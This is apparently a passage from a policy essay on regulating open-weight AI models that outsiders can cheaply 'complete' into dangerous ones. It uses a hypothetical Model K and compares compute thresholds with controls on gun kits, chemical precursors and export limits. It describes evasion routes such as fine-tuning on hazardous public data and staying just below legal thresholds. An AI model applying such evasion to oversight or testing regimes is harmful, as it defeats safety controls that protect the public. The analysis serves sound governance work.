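| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Models that are, or could easily become, seriously dangerous | 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other conditions | The definition includes easy modifications; unclear whether fine-tuning counts towards the trigger | Developers report their test results |
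| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered models and their derivatives | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Large fine-tuning makes a new covered model; smaller changes make a derivative | Original developer |
| SB 53 | Frontier models | 10^26 operations | The developer's own later training counts | Large developers, under their own frameworks |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Frontier models and some distilled ones | 10^26 operations and $100 million; $5 million for distillation | Costly distillation counts | Large developers, under their own protocols |
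| Export rule of January 2025 (withdrawn) | Unpublished weights | 10^26 operations | Publishing the weights ends the control | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Frontier models | 10^26 operations | The developer's later training counts; releasing weights can require a new assessment | Large developers; licensed outsiders assess the largest |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | Unclear | Unclear | Independent organisations |
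| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Unclear | Unclear | Independent organisations, before approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Unclear | Unclear | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Frontier models, apparently not open-weight ones | Not public | Unclear | Government, with the company's agreement |

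## What the cases share, and what a testing rule for unfinished models could say

Lawmakers in all these fields faced much the same questions: what should trigger control, how to measure how close something is to completion, who should carry the duty, and whether supplying the means of completion counts. The table compares their answers and how each rule failed or how people avoided it.

| Case | Trigger | Measure of closeness | Do the means count? | Who carries the duty | Failure or avoidance |
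|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun kits (ATF, 2022) | Someone can "readily" finish the item | Eight factors, including time, skill and tools | Yes | Makers and sellers | Sellers seem to have split blanks and tools between firms; a judge found the standard too vague |
| Gun files (Commerce) | A machine-ready file online | Work left before a machine can use the file | The file is the means | Whoever posts it | Old copies are still online |
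| Drug precursors | A name on a list | None | Yes | Mainly traders | Chemists altered the molecules |
| Chemical weapons | A forbidden purpose | None; each part counts separately | Yes | Governments | Syria's declaration had gaps; no member demanded a challenge inspection for 25 years |
| Customs Rule 2(a) | The essential character of the finished article | Shape and parts | Only parts in the same shipment | Importers | Importers can split shipments |
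| Missiles | 500 kg over 300 km | The most the design allows | Unclear for later modifications | Exporting governments | Governments check their own calculations |
| AI chips | Speed, density or transistor count | The chip as sold; since 2025, also what the silicon could hold | Dies in one package count together | Exporters and foundries | Nvidia designed chips just under the limits |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations; for modifiers, a third of the original training | Computing already done | Not in the count | Developers and large-scale modifiers | Cheap completion stays far below a third |
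| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Computing already done | No | Developers | Smaller models fall outside |

Fixed triggers were the easiest to obey and to design around. Polymer80 left a few plastic tabs on its frames, chemists moved a few atoms, and Nvidia slowed one connection. Tests of purpose or of remaining work are harder to design around, but they are also harder to prove or predict. Inspectors had trouble proving what chlorine was meant for, and gun sellers had trouble predicting what "readily" would cover. We can't tell from these examples how often such rules fail elsewhere, because they come from fields where people had strong reasons to avoid the law.

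The AI laws also differ from the older rules by measuring training compute, which is work already done. ATF considers the work left to do, and the missile rule is based on the most a design could achieve. On the earlier assumptions, training K cost $3.9 million and completing it costs $400, so the total barely changes when K becomes dangerous.

Most of the rules put the duty on suppliers, who are fewer and easier to find than the people who finish the product. Federal gun law, for example, regulates companies that sell kits but mostly not the hobbyists who assemble them. The same reasoning favours putting the main duty on K's developer. But if someone else supplies just the missing part, only the rules on files and chemicals clearly cover that person.

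### Where the comparisons break down

Nobody can recall a published model file the way police can seize a barrel of precursor chemicals. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) say that data and algorithms are hard to control partly because they are easy to copy. They cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's controls on precursors as a precedent for governing a technology through its inputs, but the input they would control for AI is computing hardware. Chips are physical and easy to count, and very few companies make them.

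That could work for the largest training runs. It would do little about K, which someone can complete on eight GPUs in 25 hours, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls. A rule for open-weight models therefore has to apply mainly before release. Some users of these models have reached the same conclusion and welcome it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, quotes the view that "enforcement becomes pointless" once companies have released the weights. The quote is weak evidence about why companies release weights.

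Unlike a pistol kit, a model also has no single obvious use, so a testing rule would do better to rely on a measured score than on a judgement about what the model is for.

Much of what people need to finish a model is also already public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that when a developer leaves hazardous data out of a model, other people can fine-tune the model on whatever such data remains on the web. A rule about what the developer supplies can't prevent that.

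### Five possible rules

The cases and the AI literature suggest five rules. Some are existing proposals, and others are inferences from older law.

- Package rule: the developer tests the model after completing it with everything it supplies, including anything it publishes later. This is an inference from ATF's treatment of jigs and split shipments.
- Budget rule: testers complete the model as well as they can within a stated budget of money, time and skill, using public materials as well as supplied ones. OpenAI ran a test of this type, and Tse and colleagues recommend them. Fixing one budget in law is an inference, mainly from the missile rule.
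- Data rule: a regulator lists hazardous kinds of training data and controls access to them. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose this for data on pathogens.
- Purpose rule: nobody may supply a model, data or code for a forbidden purpose. This is an inference from the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- Modifier rule: people who change a regulated model in a risky way take on duties of their own. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, sketch such a rule.

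The package rule has some support in legal scholarship. In *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that policymakers should stop calling whole AI systems open or closed and instead judge the openness of each component, such as the data, code and weights. If a regulator did only that, K would pass, because the weights score 35 and the dataset can't do anything by itself. But Nobel and colleagues also stress that opening one component changes what opening the others does, which is a good reason to test K and its dataset together. They set out a research agenda but don't propose such a test.

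A regulator would also need a list of what each release contains. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues that governments need to know precisely which components of a model are open. Under the package rule, the developer would have to provide this list before release, and it would cover datasets and scripts as well as weights.

### What each rule does with Model K

The verdicts below assume that the budget is $1,000, that the regulator has listed the kind of data in K's dataset, and that a skilled team starting from nothing would need $50,000 to assemble an equivalent dataset. The $50,000 figure is in line with O'Brien and colleagues' guess of tens of thousands of dollars. "Stops it" means that the developer must add safeguards or hold something back.

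| Rule | Model K | Late variant | Costly variant | Recipe variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Stops it (score of 70) | Lets it through (35) | Stops it (70) | Lets it through (35) |
| Budget of $1,000 | Stops it | Lets it through; K fails a retest once the dataset is out | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Data | Stops the dataset | Stops the stranger's dataset | Stops the dataset | Lets it through |
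| Purpose | Lets it through without proof of purpose | Same | Same | Lets it through |
| Modifier | Lets it through, because K is not a regulated model | Same | Same | Same |

The package rule gives the fairest results for the developer. It covers the two releases in which the developer supplied the dataset, but not the other two. Its weak point is the late variant, especially if the supposed stranger has ties to the developer. Williams and colleagues describe a similar loophole, in which a company barred from training on certain data creates a subsidiary to do it. They suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work. A regulator could apply the same principle to a dataset from a subsidiary or a paid partner.

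The costly variant raises a practical problem, since finding out that K reaches 70 would cost the tester $400,000. A presumption like the one in the American foundry rule would help, because the developer could then decide whether to pay for a test that might clear the model.

The evidence is ambiguous under the purpose rule. K's developer wrote a script to train K on the dataset, so it clearly meant people to complete the model. That doesn't show it wanted anyone to build a weapon, and a university group studying safeguards could release the same thing. The rule would work better against a company that advertised the completed model's dangerous ability, as some sellers of gun kits advertised the lack of background checks. It would also cover someone who completed K in order to build a weapon, but probably only after the police found out about it.

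### From $1,000 to $1,000,000

The budget rule's verdicts depend heavily on the size of the budget. At K's price of $2 per GPU-hour, the verdicts change as follows. "Yes" means the testers can bring the model to 60 or more.

| Budget | GPU-hours it could buy | Model K ($400) | Late and recipe variants on release day ($50,400) | Costly variant ($400,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 500 | Yes | No | No |
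| $10,000 | 5,000 | Yes | No | No |
| $100,000 | 50,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| $1,000,000 | 500,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Raising the testers' budget from $1,000 to $10,000 changes nothing. At $100,000 they can afford to build the missing dataset themselves, so the developer fails even when it has supplied nothing useful. At $1,000,000 they can also pay for the computing in the costly variant.

With a budget of a million dollars, testers could spend $200,000 on data, roughly what the WMDP material cost to make, and have enough left for 400,000 GPU-hours, about a fifth of what K's original training used. Many ordinary open-weight models might fail such a test, and the rule would then restrict open-weight models in general, not only kits. The test would also cost about a quarter as much as training K did, which OpenAI could afford for gpt-oss but a university could not.

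A large budget does have one advantage in Europe. For a model of K's size, the EU makes a modifier responsible only once further training costs about $1.3 million, so a developer that had tested K with $1 million would have examined most of the changes for which the modifier has no duty.

Money is only one of the limits. The costly variant needs 200,000 GPU-hours, which would take nearly three years on eight GPUs, or a month on about 280. If the rule allowed testers eight GPUs for a month, they could use only about $11,500 of computing, even with a larger budget. The skill allowance matters too. An engineer with a coding agent can now repeat in a weekend what took an expert several weeks, so a rule that specified "one competent programmer" without mentioning the programmer's tools would soon be out of date.

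Prices also change. If the cost of the same work halved every year, the costly variant would fit within a $100,000 budget after two years. A regulator would have to either update the amount, which changes the rule for developers, or leave it alone, which gradually makes the rule stricter.

Spending in stages would be a sensible compromise. Testers would first run whatever the developer supplied, then spend $10,000 on public materials, and go further only if the score was rising towards the line. K would fail at the first stage for $400, and most small research models would never reach the expensive stages. This is an inference from the costs, and nobody seems to have tried it as a legal rule.

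### Controlling the missing data

Controls on data make most sense for biological models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that these models can't assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse has to depend mostly on controls outside the model.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by the abilities it could give a model.

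| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Data that teaches general patterns in viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who used it |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
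| 4 | Data on variants in which such traits are stronger than in known natural strains | Screening beforehand, with the strictest monitoring |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The operator would also bar them from taking out the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. A scientist could therefore complete and study a model like K but could not publish the completed version.

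Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal its decision. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists, unlike many American research policies, which apply only to institutions with federal grants. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) is a companion proposal published in *Science*.

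The plan covers only newly created data, so the rule would cover K's dataset if it consisted of new measurements on dangerous viruses, but would let all four releases through if the developer had compiled the dataset from published papers. This limit is realistic because nobody can withdraw the old data, but it means the rule would do nothing about the public sequences that outsiders used to fine-tune Evo 2.

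The scientific evidence for the levels is still limited. The group describes them as hypotheses that need testing, even though some of its members had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data its developers left out. The group assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain an ability, and in particular that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave matter more than genetic sequences. But it concedes that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can generalise that well, controls on the measurements would miss much of the data that matters.

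The wording also needs to be more precise. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research policy as too vague because it makes scientists judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define their own levels. They expect the board to replace it with objective lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Such lists would be easier to follow, but they would bring back the problem of designer precursors.

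Checking users is also an unsolved problem. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, recommends giving some material only to verified scientists. It says that other fields verify people through their institutions, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI biosecurity. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a separate proposal, from the biosecurity programme NTI|bio, to apply access tiers to the biological AI tools themselves. The two proposals would fit together, because K's weights and its dataset could each have an access level, but someone would still have to check what they do in combination.

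### Duties on the people who finish the model

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance. If governments regulate the original developers, the rules should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would regulate modifiers directly only as a last resort, if serious harm continued. This order makes sense because Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and verified cases of harm from a modification were scarce.

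Their sketch of a rule for modifiers applies only if the original model is already regulated. K isn't, because its training compute is below every threshold, so the rule wouldn't cover anyone who modifies it. They chose this condition to keep the rule from spreading to models that are otherwise unregulated. But it gives the modifier rule the same gap as the compute thresholds, although they acknowledge that a less advanced model could become dangerous after a large improvement.

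If K were regulated, the rule would cover a modifier who knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to expect an unacceptable risk, such as a much higher score on dangerous tasks. Training K on new data needn't change its refusals, although one could argue that leaving the data out was itself a safeguard. Doubling K's hazard score should be enough to meet the second condition. Whoever completed K, in any of the four variants, would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

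A company would probably comply with a testing rule, but an anonymous attacker would not. Williams and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where a firm that modifies a certified aircraft must show how the change affects the whole aircraft. The aviation rule works partly because aircraft are few and hard to hide, whereas a completed copy of K fits on a portable drive.

They also discuss requiring original developers to leave "buffers", or safety margins, for likely modifications. A buffer takes less work than completing the model, but it handles kits poorly. K scores 35 and the line is at 60, so only a buffer of at least 25 points would stop it. That buffer would also stop every other model that scored 35, including those that no available dataset could make dangerous.

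Liability could achieve some of what a testing rule would. Nobel and colleagues explain that American law may currently protect developers who release weights or data "as is", because they can argue that they gave up control and didn't cause what happened next. That argument should be weaker for a developer who supplied both the dataset and the script, since that developer could easily have foreseen the result. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models responsible for foreseeable harm. Neither approach would help much if the harm were a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

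### Objections and replies

A testing rule shouldn't use "unfinished" as its trigger, because every base model is unfinished and critics could fairly say that such a rule has no natural boundary. The package rule instead applies when a model reaches a score of 60 after someone has used the supplied materials, and a base model released with ordinary training data would usually stay below that. The budget rule is more open to the objection because its boundary is a number that somebody chose, and at $1,000,000 it might cover most capable open-weight models.

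Developers might also object that a test with many factors is too vague to follow and that people can design around a fixed number. Williams and colleagues see the second weakness in limits on a modification's cost, compute or data, because a modifier can stop just below them. Under a $1,000 budget rule, K's developer could publish a dataset that costs $1,100 to run. The package rule would cover that release because it has no cost limit. A regulator could publish the hazard line and the budget as numbers but let testers choose their methods. Some developers would then aim for a completed score of 59, so the line should include some margin for error.

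A more serious objection is that the package rule would burden open science, because the most open developers would have the most to test. The burden would be small for releases like Olmo 3, whose finished version already exists, and for small research models like those of O'Brien and colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling a small amount of dangerous data could even make it easier to publish weights, because it would be harder for outsiders to finish the models. That is plausible where the data is new and rare, but much less so where substitutes are public.

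Access controls would still delay some legitimate work. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers whether controls would cause delays in the first weeks of a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help only after someone declares such an outbreak, and early data may be most valuable before then.

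Foreign developers could ignore a national rule, and their models would be just as easy to download. The EU's rules do apply to foreign companies that place models on its market, and large hosting sites could refuse releases that hadn't passed a test. Neither measure would stop a file from spreading through BitTorrent. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their plan can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts something similar. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access to open models, if governments do nothing else, moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. This seems a stronger argument against bans than against testing, because the government and potential victims can also learn from a test what to prepare for.

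Suppose next that another open-weight model already scores 70. K's developer could argue that completing K does no further harm. That may be true of K, but publishing the dataset would still make matters worse if it raised the stronger model's score from 70 to 80. A regulator who accepted this defence should therefore ask the developer to try the dataset on the best open models as well. Even then, a long series of releases could cross the hazard line in small steps unless an absolute limit also applied.

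Finally, no test can set a limit on what future techniques could do, so a completed-model test should carry a date and a list of the methods the testers used. Because nobody can withdraw published weights, the original decision has to include any allowance for future methods. A margin of 5 points would stop a model that scored 56 in testing, but not K's late variant, which scored 35 on release day and became dangerous because of a dataset created later.
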